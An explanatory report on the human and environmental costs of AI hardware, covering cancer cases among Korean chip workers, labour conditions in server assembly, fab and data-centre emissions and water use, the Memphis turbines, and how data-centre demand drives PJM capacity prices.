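In a leading-edge fab, overhead rails carry the wafers and few people touch them. Operators and process engineers follow production on screens, while maintenance crews open the machines to clean and repair them. Everyone in the cleanroom wears a head-to-toe suit, which keeps dust and skin flakes off the wafers but does not stop vapours. The particle filters do not remove vapours either, and the cleanroom recirculates most of its air.

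### Chemicals in the fab

Fabs use solvents, acids, metals, light-sensitive coatings and toxic gases such as arsine and phosphine. *Physicochemical Characteristics and Occupational Exposure of Silica Particles as Byproducts* explains that the machines also clean their own chambers with nitrogen trifluoride or chlorine trifluoride. Almost all the machines are closed while they run, and exhaust systems remove what is left over. The risk is therefore probably highest when somebody opens a machine, changes a part or connects a new supply of chemicals.

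Chip companies often leave work with chemicals and waste to subcontractors. The South Korean news site Pressian reported in November 2026 on subcontracted engineers who fell ill after working in the rooms that pipe chemicals to the whole fab. Another Pressian report that month described the death of a man who had treated wastewater and cleaned up dust at a chip plant.

The chemicals that such workers handled are often hard to identify. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein et al., 2026) cites a 2020 study of chip workplaces in which a third of the chemical products contained at least one trade-secret ingredient. Only 29 per cent of the chemical constituents had an occupational exposure limit, the maximum concentration that workers may breathe.

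### Leukaemia at Samsung

Hwang Yu-mi, who worked at a Samsung chip plant, died of leukaemia in 2007, aged 22. South Korea's workers' compensation agency rejected her family's claim, but a court later accepted that her work had caused the disease. Her father, Hwang Sang-gi, helped to found Banolim, a group that campaigns for sick electronics workers, and other families came forward with similar cases.

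Researchers test whether a disease is unusually common in a workforce by dividing the number of deaths from it among all the workers by the number expected among people of the same age and sex in the general population, because a list of cases alone can't show this. Lee, Cho and Shin (2023) made this comparison in *Lymphohematopoietic cancer mortality among Korean semiconductor manufacturing workers* for 65,782 people who had worked at one Korean chip company between 1998 and 2012. They matched the company's personnel records to death certificates up to the end of 2015.

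| Group | Leukaemia deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 8.3 | 1.20 | 0.58 to 2.21 |
| Women | 8 | 4.5 | 1.77 | 0.76 to 3.49 |
| Women who were operators | 8 | 2.7 | 2.92 | 1.26 to 5.76 |

All eight women who died of leukaemia were operators, who ran the production machines or inspected the products. Chance alone would rarely produce so many deaths in this group. But the numbers are small, the researchers compared several groups, and they had no measurements of what anyone had breathed.

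The true ratio could also be higher, because people with serious illnesses are less likely to get or keep a factory job. This healthy worker effect means that comparing workers with the general population can hide a real risk. Women at the company died of all causes 71 per cent as often as other women of their age, and men 24 per cent as often as other men of their age.

Lee and colleagues also report that female operators who started before 2005 died of leukaemia 14.5 times as often as expected. That figure is probably too high. The study covers at most 11 years for women hired in 2005 or later, but 13.4 years for the average operator, so the earlier recruits must account for more than 40 per cent of the total years and a similar share of the 2.7 expected deaths. If seven of the eight women who died were earlier recruits, as the confidence interval implies, the ratio would be at most 6.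 Even so, most of the deaths were among women who had started in older fabs.

Other studies have found less risk. *Semiconductor Work, Leukemia, and Cancer Risk* (Kim, Sung and colleagues, 2022) combined research from Asia, Europe and the United States on people who worked in the industry between 1965 and 2009. Fab workers were about as likely to get leukaemia as colleagues outside the fab (ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.41). But only three or four studies made this comparison for each cancer, and the review rated seven of its nine studies low-quality. An average over all fab workers could also hide a threefold risk in one job.

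South Korea's occupational safety institute at first found no increase in leukaemia among chip workers, but it found 2.3 times the expected number of cases of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, another blood cancer, among the women. In 2019, after following the workers for longer, it concluded that blood cancers were related to chip work. Women in the industry died of leukaemia 1.7 times as often as women in general and 2.3 times as often as other employed women. *Health Status, Health-Related Factors and Work Environment in Korean Semiconductor Workers* also reports the institute's caution that there were few cases and that closer medical attention may have led to more of them being detected.

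Taken together, the studies make it likely that older Korean fabs raised the risk of blood cancer for the women who ran the machines, but they don't identify the chemical responsible. Benzene, which causes leukaemia, is a plausible cause. Some industrial solvents once contained it as an impurity, and some fab chemicals give it off when they react. Investigators who measured the air in Korean fabs found very little benzene, but nobody can now measure what the air contained in the 1990s.

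The evidence on miscarriage is stronger. American studies in the 1980s and 1990s linked it to solvents called glycol ethers, and chipmakers then phased out the most harmful ones.

### The settlement and newer cases

Samsung and Banolim agreed to binding arbitration in 2018. According to GoodElectronics' *Samsung to compensate infirm workers from 1984 onward, arbitration decision demands*, the decision covers people who worked for at least a year in chip or display plants, for Samsung or its contractors, between May 1984 and October 2028. The broadcaster DW reports that the decision covers 16 types of cancer, other diseases, miscarriages and congenital conditions in workers' children. The maximum payment is 150 million won, then about $133,000. Campaigners had counted about 240 people with work-related illnesses, of whom around 80 had died, according to ABS-CBN's *Samsung apologizes for cancer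 cases in semiconductor factories*.

Samsung's co-president, Kim Ki-nam, apologised in public that November, and the company accepted that it had managed health risks poorly. The settlement spared families years in court, but its payments don't depend on proof that the work caused the disease, so it adds nothing to the medical evidence. The courts had also become more sympathetic. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that if an employer's secrecy made the cause of a worker's illness hard to prove, judges should weigh that in the worker's favour.

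Machines have taken over much of the work that fab operators once did by hand, and the industry has largely stopped using trichloroethylene, a solvent that causes cancer. But Kim and colleagues point out that subcontracted workers now do much of the maintenance, which can still expose them to chemicals, and that researchers know little about these workers' health. Lee and colleagues left them out of their study because the company had no personnel records for them.

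New cases continue to appear, many of them among subcontractors:

- In July 2026 a subcontracted worker with lung cancer died while waiting for official recognition, according to Choi (2026), in *Samsung Subcontractor Dies Awaiting Recognition of His Illness*. His medicine cost 8 million won a month, so the settlement's maximum payment would have covered it for less than 19 months.
- In August a subcontracted worker in his forties at a Samsung chip plant died 20 days after doctors diagnosed blood cancer (Choi, *Samsung Chip Subcontractor Dies 20 Days After Diagnosis*).
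- In October workers and bereaved families filed claims over blood cancer, breast cancer and brain tumours at the memory maker SK Hynix (Choi, *SK Hynix Chip Workers File Collective Compensation Claims*).
- In November Banolim said it knew of 12 people with blood cancer at Samsung's Hwaseong site alone, according to Pressian.

These cases are a reason to investigate, but they don't show how high the risk is today. About 7 in every 100,000 South Koreans get leukaemia each year, so a site with tens of thousands of workers would have some cases even if the work were harmless. A new study would need to include subcontractors and follow workers for decades, because these cancers can take many years to develop.

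*SK Hynix fluorine leaks trigger safety inspections* (Chen, 2026) reports that the labour ministry began to inspect 25 chipmakers, including SK Hynix, after several leaks of fluorine gas.

### Who assembles AI servers

Server assembly involves far fewer toxic chemicals than chipmaking. Machines do most of the soldering, while workers fit cold plates, connectors and cables, put trays into racks, and test the racks for faults and leaks. The main dangers are heavy lifting, repetitive work and long hours.

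Foxconn and Quanta assemble AI servers in Taoyuan, Taiwan, and Foxconn also assembles them in Guadalajara, Mexico. Wistron's subsidiary Wiwynn has plants in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, and Johor, Malaysia. Foxconn and local companies such as Inspur build servers in China. In 2025 NVIDIA announced that Foxconn would build its systems in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth, with mass production due to begin in 2026.

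Very little evidence has been published about working conditions on AI server lines. Most investigations concern phones and other electronics, often made by the same companies. The closest is *Servants of Servers*, a 2015 report by the Danish research group Danwatch. It found students assembling ordinary servers for HP, Dell and Lenovo at a Wistron plant in Zhongshan, China. Their schools had told them they would not graduate if they refused.

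In 2019 The Guardian reported that Foxconn had used more than a thousand students to make Amazon's smart speakers in Hengyang, some of them on illegal night shifts and overtime. Foxconn admitted the breaches. In 2025 the campaign group China Labor Watch investigated Foxconn's iPhone factory in Zhengzhou. It reported that agency and other temporary workers made up more than half of the workforce at peak times, although Chinese law limits agency workers to 10 per cent. It also found working weeks of 60 to 75 hours.

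AI server lines may need fewer temporary workers, because demand has been high all year, whereas phone factories hire for the launch of a new model. But server makers have also had to expand quickly, which encourages them to hire through agencies.

In Taiwan and Malaysia the main concern is migrant workers' debt. Many factory workers come from countries such as the Philippines, Indonesia, Vietnam and Nepal and borrow to pay recruiters at home. Taiwanese law also lets brokers charge them a monthly fee of up to 1,800 Taiwan dollars (about $55). A worker who has to repay a loan and needs the employer's permission to stay in the country can't easily complain or leave. The labour-rights group Verité interviewed 501 electronics workers in Malaysia for a 2014 report and judged that 28 per cent were in forced labour. The industry's main code of conduct now requires employers to pay recruitment fees,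 but an employer may not know what a recruiter in the worker's home country has charged.

Mexican electronics factories long relied on agencies that hired workers on repeated short contracts. A 2021 law banned most labour subcontracting, though its effect on server plants is unclear. The Texas plants are too new for much independent evidence to exist.

### Water, gases and electricity

Companies seldom publish environmental figures for a single fab. Intel's Ocotillo campus in Arizona, which makes general-purpose processors, is an exception. The Guardian reported its figures for the first three months of 2021:

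| | Three months | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh water | 927 million gallons (3.5 billion litres) | 39 million litres a day |
| Electricity | 561 million kilowatt-hours | 260 megawatts |
| Waste | nearly 15,000 tons, about 60% hazardous | about 165 tons a day |

Filters and resins remove almost every particle, microbe and dissolved salt from much of the water to make ultrapure water for rinsing wafers. Intel treats and returns much of what it withdraws, so the campus uses up less water than the table suggests.

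Arnez-Jordan and colleagues state that a square metre of wafer requires thousands of tonnes of water. This looks too high. TSMC took in roughly 100 million tonnes of water in 2023 and shipped about 12 million wafers, or a little over 8 tonnes per wafer. A 12-inch wafer has an area of 0.07 square metres, so that is around 120 tonnes per square metre. Plants recycle water, so more than this flows over the wafers, but probably not tens of times more. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026) note in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* that the water use figures AI companies publish usually leave out chipmaking.

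Several of the gases that fabs use for etching and cleaning are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of nitrogen trifluoride warms the planet as much as about 16,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of carbon tetrafluoride as much as 6,630 tonnes. Carbon tetrafluoride stays in the air for about 50,000 years. Burners and plasma units on the exhaust can destroy most of these gases, so a fab's emissions depend heavily on how many of its machines have those units and how well those units work.

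Fabs also use PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds that break down extremely slowly in nature. Some PFAS harm health, and researchers have hardly studied others. Fabs use them in light-sensitive coatings, coolants, seals and pump lubricants. In an analysis of wastewater from three American electronics fabs, published in 2021, Cornell University researchers found several hundred nanograms per litre of the PFAS they could measure precisely, as well as many compounds that routine tests don't cover. Chipmakers can replace PFAS in some uses, but they have no proven substitute for some of the coatings used in the finest lithography.

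Electricity is the largest source of emissions for many fabs. TSMC uses around 9 per cent of Taiwan's electricity, most of which comes from gas and coal. The electricity it buys accounts for about half of its reported emissions.

### How a life-cycle assessment works

A life-cycle assessment adds up the environmental effects of a product from mining to disposal. Researchers choose a unit, such as one server, and decide which stages to include. They list the materials and energy used in each stage and multiply each quantity by an emission factor, such as the carbon dioxide released per kilogram of aluminium. They convert other greenhouse gases to the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century. The total is in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, shortened to "kilograms" in the rest of this section.

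*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assesses five of Google's TPUs. The researchers all work for Google, which gave them access to the chip designs and to power readings from its data centres. Their unit is one AI computer, made up of the TPUs and the ordinary server that controls them. They count a share of the data centre building but not racks, network equipment or separate storage. The electricity figures come from measurements, but the chipmaking figures come largely from a computer model of a fab, so the estimates of operating emissions are more reliable than those of embodied emissions.

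The TPU v6e, released in 2024, has embodied emissions of 692 kilograms per chip. Making and transporting the TPU accounts for 323 kilograms, its share of the control server for 260 and its share of the building for 109. Across the five TPUs, memory accounts for about 38 per cent of manufacturing emissions. Making newer TPUs causes more emissions, but they also perform many more calculations. Total emissions per calculation fell by about two-thirds from the TPU v4i of 2020 to the v6e.

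### Two figures for the H100

*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, published in July 2026, estimates that making one H100 card emits 225 kilograms. NVIDIA's own study gives 1,312 kilograms for a board with eight cards, or 164 kilograms each. The July study uses a simple formula based on the area of the processor, the amount of memory and a fixed allowance for everything else:

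emissions = 1.97 × processor area in cm² + 1.84 × memory in gigabytes + 33.4

| Part | July 2026 study | Same formula, 80 GB of memory | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 176 kg | 147 kg | 68 kg |
| Processor | 16 kg | 16 kg | 42 kg |
| Everything else | 33 kg | 33 kg | 53 kg |
| Total | 225 kg | 197 kg | 164 kg |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Almost half of the gap seems to come from comparing different cards. A memory figure of 176 kilograms corresponds to 96 gigabytes, the capacity of a rarer version of the H100, but NVIDIA's eight-card board uses the 80-gigabyte version. The middle column corrects for this.

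The rest of the gap comes from the assumptions about each part. The formula uses the average density of memory made between 2015 and 2021. Newer memory fits more data on each square centimetre, so the formula probably overstates its emissions. For the processor, the formula uses data from Intel's 14-nanometre production, which probably understates the emissions of a much more advanced chip. NVIDIA's figure is probably more accurate for this card, but NVIDIA sells the card, and outsiders can't check all the data behind the figure.

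The formula is more useful for rough totals. It gives about 700,000 tonnes for all the AI cards that NVIDIA sold in the year to September 2024, with a range of 430,000 to 1.07 million. That is about 0.001 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. The study leaves out water use and toxic pollution because there is too little open data on either.

### Making the chip versus running it

The TPU v6e shows how embodied emissions compare with those from electricity. Eight of these chips and their control server draw 2,173 watts on average, or about 272 watts per chip. Schneider and colleagues assume a life of six years (52,560 hours) and add 10 per cent for cooling and other overheads:

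0.272 kW × 52,560 hours × 1.10 ≈ 15,700 kilowatt-hours

Multiplying this by the emissions per kilowatt-hour gives the operating emissions. The embodied emissions stay at 692 kilograms in every case.

| Electricity | Grams per kWh | Operating emissions | Embodied share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the grids Google used in 2023 | 366 | 5,750 kg | 11% |
| After credit for clean power matched hour by hour | 212 | 3,330 kg | 17% |
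| After credit for all clean power bought that year | 135 | 2,120 kg | 25% |
| Google's cleanest regions, matched hour by hour | 31 | 490 kg | 59% |

Making the chip causes 692 kilograms of emissions, and running it uses 15,700 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Making and running it therefore cause equal emissions on a grid that emits 44 grams per kilowatt-hour. On a cleaner grid, such as Sweden's, making the chip causes more.

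The first three rows describe the same electricity. Google's usual accounting method (the third row) gives a company credit for clean power it buys anywhere in a large region, such as North America, at any time of year. A company can therefore run a data centre on gas power at night and count solar power from a distant state against it. Hour-by-hour matching is stricter because it requires the clean power to come from the same grid at the same time as the data centre uses electricity.

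The result also depends on how long the chip stays in use. If Google replaced it after three years, its lifetime operating emissions on the average grid would halve to about 2,870 kilograms, and the embodied share would rise from 11 to 19 per cent. Whether early replacement is worse for the climate depends on how much more efficient the new chip is.

Annual company reports give different results because companies count all the emissions from making a server in the year they buy it. Hardware manufacture made up about 32 per cent of Google's reported emissions in 2023, partly because the company was buying so many new machines.

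Cleaner electricity for data centres does not reduce the 692 kilograms emitted in manufacturing. Schneider and colleagues estimate that manufacturing emissions would fall by 47 per cent if the factories also ran on 90 per cent clean power. Google can choose where to build its data centres, but most of the factories are in East Asia, belong to other companies and use grids with a much smaller share of clean power.

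## Data centres' electricity and water, and who pays for them

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough to power about 95,000 American homes for a year. The IEA reported in April 2026 that data centres' use had grown by 17 per cent in 2025, which would bring it to roughly 485 TWh.

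Most of that electricity ran ordinary computing, such as websites, video and company databases. The IEA attributes about 15 per cent of the 2024 total, or some 60 TWh, to servers with accelerators, and their share is growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips could draw more than 10 gigawatts. At 10 gigawatts all year, they would use about 88 TWh. This figure would be higher if it included cooling and the other parts of the servers, and lower if it allowed for idle time.

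Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres in the United States used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the country's total. AI servers used a little over 40 TWh of this.

### Checking the forecasts

| Forecast | Starting point | Projection | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley (2024), United States | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 | 13% to 27% |
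| IEA (2025), United States | 183 TWh in 2024 | 426 TWh in 2030 | 15% |
| IEA (2025), world | 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh in 2030 | 15% |

Data centres' electricity use grew slightly faster worldwide in 2025 than the IEA's forecast requires, though one year is a weak test. For the United States, steady growth along the IEA's path gives about 320 TWh in 2028, just below the bottom of Lawrence Berkeley's range. The forecasts' starting points are also estimates. Lawrence Berkeley multiplies the number of servers it thinks are installed by their typical power draw and then adds cooling.

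Grid operators expect much more growth than the IEA does. PJM Interconnection runs the largest American grid, which stretches from New Jersey to Illinois and includes northern Virginia, the region with the most data centres in the world. PJM expects peak demand to rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030 and attributes about 30 of them to data centres. If these data centres used 80 per cent of their peak power on average, they would need 210 TWh a year. The IEA expects data centres' annual use in the whole country to grow by 243 TWh over the same period. PJM serves only about a fifth of Americans, and Texas, Georgia and Arizona are also building quickly, so at least one of these forecasts is probably wrong.

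Utilities' forecasts can be too high because a developer may ask several utilities to supply the same project. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, compares forecast and actual new large loads for summer 2025. These loads were 14 per cent above forecast around Chicago and 12 per cent above in the territory of Dominion, a Virginia utility. In three other zones, the expected loads did not appear at all.

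### Why developers build their own power plants

A data centre can be ready in two or three years, but a new power station takes much longer. New gas plants in PJM waited an average of 7.4 years between applying for a grid connection and getting an agreement, according to a 2026 study cited by Lahvis and colleagues. PJM used to study applications one at a time, and whenever a speculative project dropped out, engineers had to redo some of the work. It now studies projects in batches and requires larger deposits. The first full batch drew 811 projects totalling 220 gigawatts.

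An approved plant still needs permits and equipment. Three companies supply most of the world's large gas turbines. At the end of 2025 they had orders for about 110 gigawatts, while the world's factories could make only 60 to 70. Gas plants due to open in 2026 and 2027 cost between $1,116 and $1,427 per kilowatt, but by early 2026 some estimates for new ones had reached $3,000.

The data centre also has to wait for a grid connection, because the utility may need to build lines and substations. Many developers therefore install smaller turbines or gas engines on site, because they can usually get these sooner than a large power station.

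This can pay even when the electricity is expensive. If a one-gigawatt data centre contains $30 billion of servers that will last five years, leaving them idle for a year wastes about $6 billion of their value. Paying 4 cents more per kilowatt-hour than the grid price would add only about $350 million a year.

### Air pollution in Memphis

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now part of SpaceX), opened a data centre called Colossus in a former appliance factory in south Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. By spring 2025, aerial photographs from the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the site, showed 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts.

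None of the turbines had an air permit. Local officials had treated them as temporary equipment that didn't need one. A federal rule in January 2026 made clear that turbines like these do need a permit.

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone, and smaller amounts of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The nearby neighbourhoods, including Boxtown, are mostly Black and already had an oil refinery, a steel mill and a gas power station.

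The best-known pollution figure is the law centre's estimate, calculated from manufacturers' data and assuming heavy use, that the 35 turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The county's July 2025 permit covers 15 turbines with pollution controls and allows 87 tons a year. Actual emissions in the first year depended on how many turbines ran, for how long and with what controls.

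Measurements of air quality are less clear. Tests for the city on two days in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they did not cover ozone. Time magazine reported that the University of Tennessee had analysed satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79 per cent since xAI arrived, while average levels had risen by 3 per cent. This suggests occasional spikes and little change on most days. Traffic and weather also affect nitrogen dioxide levels, and neither set of measurements can show whether anybody became ill.

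National estimates of harm to health rely on even more modelling. *The Unpaid Toll*, a 2024 study by researchers at two Californian universities, estimated that air pollution from American data centres could cost more than $20 billion a year by 2030. It estimated emissions from power stations and backup generators, modelled how the pollution spreads, predicted the resulting illnesses and deaths, and put a price on them, so an error at any step affects the total.

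xAI put turbines for its second Memphis data centre across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators approved 41 of them in March 2026. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April over turbines that had already been running there without a permit.

### Water in dry areas

Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. Many data centres get rid of this heat by evaporating water, and each kilowatt-hour of heat takes about 1.5 litres. A 100-megawatt data centre that relied entirely on evaporation would use:

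100,000 kW × 24 hours × 1.5 litres = 3.6 million litres a day

That is about as much as 3,200 American households use. Cooling with outside air or sealed water loops needs far less water but usually more electricity, especially on hot days, when the grid is also under the most strain. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin racks can run on cooling water as warm as 45°C, which outside air can cool in most climates without evaporation.

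Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed 66 billion litres of water in 2023, roughly 0.1 per cent of what the country's public water systems supply. It estimated that generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion litres more, but this figure is modelled and includes evaporation from hydropower reservoirs.

Data centres can use a large share of local water even when their share of national use is small. In The Dalles, a small city in the dry part of Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The city had sued a newspaper to keep the figures secret. The figures measure how much water was withdrawn, not whether the city ran short, and Google agreed to pay for new water infrastructure there. In places such as Phoenix, where cities already compete with farms for water, new data centres leave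 less for everyone else in a drought. How much less depends on the cooling system, so regulators need figures for individual sites, which many operators don't publish.

### How PJM's capacity auction works

The costs of electricity reach much further than the air pollution. Customers in PJM pay for the energy they use and also pay a capacity charge, which keeps enough power plants available for the hours of highest demand. PJM sets the price in an auction:

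1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year that runs from June to May. Utilities report the data centres they expect, and PJM adds these to its forecast.
2. PJM adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, currently 20 per cent. It simulates 40,300 years of weather and plant failures to find the reserve at which supply would fall short on one day in ten years.
3. PJM decides how much it will pay for different amounts of capacity. Under its standard rules, it pays the maximum price if it can get only 99 per cent of what it needs, half that price at 101.5 per cent and nothing at 106 per cent.
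4. Power plant owners offer capacity at the lowest price they will accept. PJM counts only as much of each plant as it expects to have during the worst hours.
5. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and stops where supply meets its demand curve. Every accepted plant gets the price at that point.
6. PJM charges the companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses according to their share of peak demand. They pass the cost on to their customers.

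The fifth step makes new demand very expensive for everyone else. For example, a market might have 100 gigawatts of plants whose owners would accept $50 per megawatt per day, so capacity costs $1.8 billion a year. If new data centres then add 2 gigawatts of demand, which only plants offered at $300 can meet, all the plants get $300 and the total rises to $11.2 billion. The data centres pay their 2 per cent share, about $220 million. The other customers pay $9.1 billion more than before, nearly all of it to plants that already existed.

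PJM's demand curve is so steep that, if supply stays the same, a 7 per cent increase in the amount PJM needs raises the price from zero to the maximum. In the latest auction, a 7 per cent increase was about 11 gigawatts, a little over a third of the growth that PJM expects from data centres by 2030.

The queues and turbine shortages have prevented most of the new plant construction that high prices should encourage. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) reports only about 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades in the July 2026 auction, which fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needed. Lahvis and colleagues cite a calculation by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that new supply would get only 7 per cent of the $163 billion in capacity payments expected through 2033.

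### The market monitor's estimate

An independent company, Monitoring Analytics, watches PJM's markets for abuses. After each auction it recalculates the result with data-centre demand removed and everything else unchanged, and attributes the difference in total cost to data centres. For the last four auctions, that difference was $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46 per cent, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

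| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Due to data centres | Extra capacity bought because of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no figure | no figure |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (64%) | 1.7% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) | 0.7% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) | 1.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) | no figure |

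Price limits make the falling percentages a poor measure of how much data centres matter. Since the 2026/27 auction, PJM has had a temporary price cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175, which limit how much extra demand can change the price. The monitor calculates that data centres raised the cost for 2027/28 by 65.5 per cent with these limits, and would have raised it by 283 per cent without them.

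Most of the money is for data centres that did not exist at the time of the auctions. In the first three of the four auctions, forecast growth accounted for $21.3 billion of the $23.1 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres, according to Utility Dive. If developers cancel these projects, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

Dividing $29.4 billion among PJM's 66 million residents gives about $445 each over four years. This is an upper bound on what residents pay directly, because businesses and data centres also pay capacity charges. If households pay 40 per cent, roughly their share of American electricity sales, the amount falls to $178 per resident, or about $45 a year. PJM says the auction totals overstate customers' costs, because some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

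The monitor's method may also overstate the effect because it assumes that the same plants would be on offer without data centres. Its estimate for 2025/26 implies that the average price would have been about $110 without data centres. Some plants might have closed at that price, which would have pushed the price back up.

However, the $29.4 billion leaves out any increase in the price of energy and the cost of power lines. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's wholesale power costs rose by 46 per cent to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor had analysed by August. Data-centre load made up 9 per cent of that total, which covers energy as well as capacity.

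### Is PJM's model to blame?

The research firm SemiAnalysis puts much of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, rebuilt the model PJM uses to estimate its capacity. They conclude that it misses 3.8 gigawatts from existing plants. Gas turbines produce more power in cold air, and owners have protected their plants better against winter weather since Winter Storm Elliott shut many of them down in December 2022.

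Boswall and colleagues estimate that a small correction to supply would have saved $6.7 billion for 2025/26 and $4.9 billion for 2026/27, because the demand curve is steep.

SemiAnalysis sells data on power plants and data centres to the industry, and its article advertises the paid version of its model. Data-centre companies would benefit if the public blamed PJM for higher bills. But part of the argument has independent support. Lahvis and colleagues report that the market monitor also thinks plant failures in past storms may be a poor guide to future ones, since PJM now prepares earlier for bad weather. PJM replies that there is too little evidence that mass failures won't happen again. A consultancy hired by PJM found that PJM's model was generally reasonable but needed some improvements.

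Even if SemiAnalysis is right about the 3.8 gigawatts, data centres could still be responsible for most of the increase. The monitor calculates the savings from removing data centres from the actual auction, while SemiAnalysis calculates the savings from adding supply to it. These savings overlap, so adding them together would double-count. The missing supply was so valuable because growing demand had used up PJM's spare capacity. At the growth rate PJM expects, data centres would use up another 3.8 gigawatts in about nine months.

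### Can data centres lower other people's bills?

Data centres can lower other customers' bills if they pay more towards the grid than they add to its costs. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour towards those costs. A data centre then buys another 2 TWh. If serving it adds $100 million a year to the grid's costs, the charge for everyone falls to 9.2 cents. If it adds $400 million, the charge rises to 11.7 cents. At $200 million the charge stays the same, because the data centre adds as much cost per kilowatt-hour as existing customers do.

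Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in US states where demand grew faster. This is a correlation, and low prices may have attracted some of the new demand. Many grids also had spare capacity in those years.

Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centres were paying their full share of costs under existing electricity rates. But they expected the industry's growth to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation, because the state would need many new power plants and power lines.

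These findings fit together. A new data centre can reduce bills where the grid has room for it, and PJM no longer has room.

### The backstop and the December 2026 auction

In July 2026 PJM's board proposed a one-off "backstop" auction to buy the missing 6.8 gigawatts from new plants at fixed prices for 15 years. PJM would divide the cost among areas according to their expected growth in demand, but leave each state to decide whether data centres or all customers paid. If a state did not decide, PJM's default method could spread the cost among all electricity suppliers in the area. The Joint Consumer Advocates, who represent customers in several states, had objected in March that suppliers without data centres shouldn't pay for other companies' demand.

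Boswall and colleagues add that no data-centre company had committed to paying for the contracts, some of which would run until 2043. If the expected data centres went elsewhere, households could have to pay for them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees PJM, shared some of the concern about costs. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* that FERC approved only part of the plan in September and that PJM postponed the auction.

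PJM's next regular capacity auction, for the year starting in June 2029, is due to run from 9 to 15 December 2026. *PJM capacity auction opens December 9* (Liu, 2026) gives lower and upper price limits of $181.91 and $337.83 per megawatt-day. At the upper limit, as much capacity as PJM bought last time would cost about $17 billion.

On 27 November, consumer advocates from Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC to delay this auction because the forecast includes data centres that may never open. The market monitor also opposes holding it as planned (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM says the auction should go ahead because the price cap protects customers and a delay would be disruptive (Focal News, 2026, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*). FERC has not yet ruled.

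PJM has somewhat tightened the rules for its forecasts. A new load of at least 50 megawatts now counts as firm only if the developer has committed money and signed a contract for electricity service, construction or long-term supply. This should remove some speculative projects from the forecasts, but a developer can still abandon a project afterwards.

### Separate tariffs

Many utilities now have special rates for data centres. Since July 2025, new data centres in AEP Ohio's territory have had to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many earlier requests were speculative. Dominion has a similar rate that starts in 2027.

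Such tariffs protect other customers from paying for unused lines and substations. They do little about the capacity price, which PJM sets for the whole region, so an Ohio data centre that pays its full bill can still raise the price for a family in New Jersey.

### Bringing power or accepting cuts

The market monitor wants to take data centres out of the regular auction. They would have to arrange their own new supply or buy it in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Higher prices for new plants would then no longer raise the payments to existing ones. This is the most direct solution to the problem in PJM, provided that the supply is new, because a data centre that buys an existing plant's output leaves less for other customers.

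PJM's board has proposed a milder version. Large loads that start after 1 June 2027 could connect without bringing new supply, but PJM would cut their power first in a shortage. It would also leave some of them out of future capacity auctions until enough new supply was available. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator cut off large new loads in an emergency.

Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new load if the new users cut back for short periods, giving up 0.25 per cent of their yearly electricity use, or about 22 hours at full power. The researchers modelled this from past demand and didn't check whether every local power line could carry the load.

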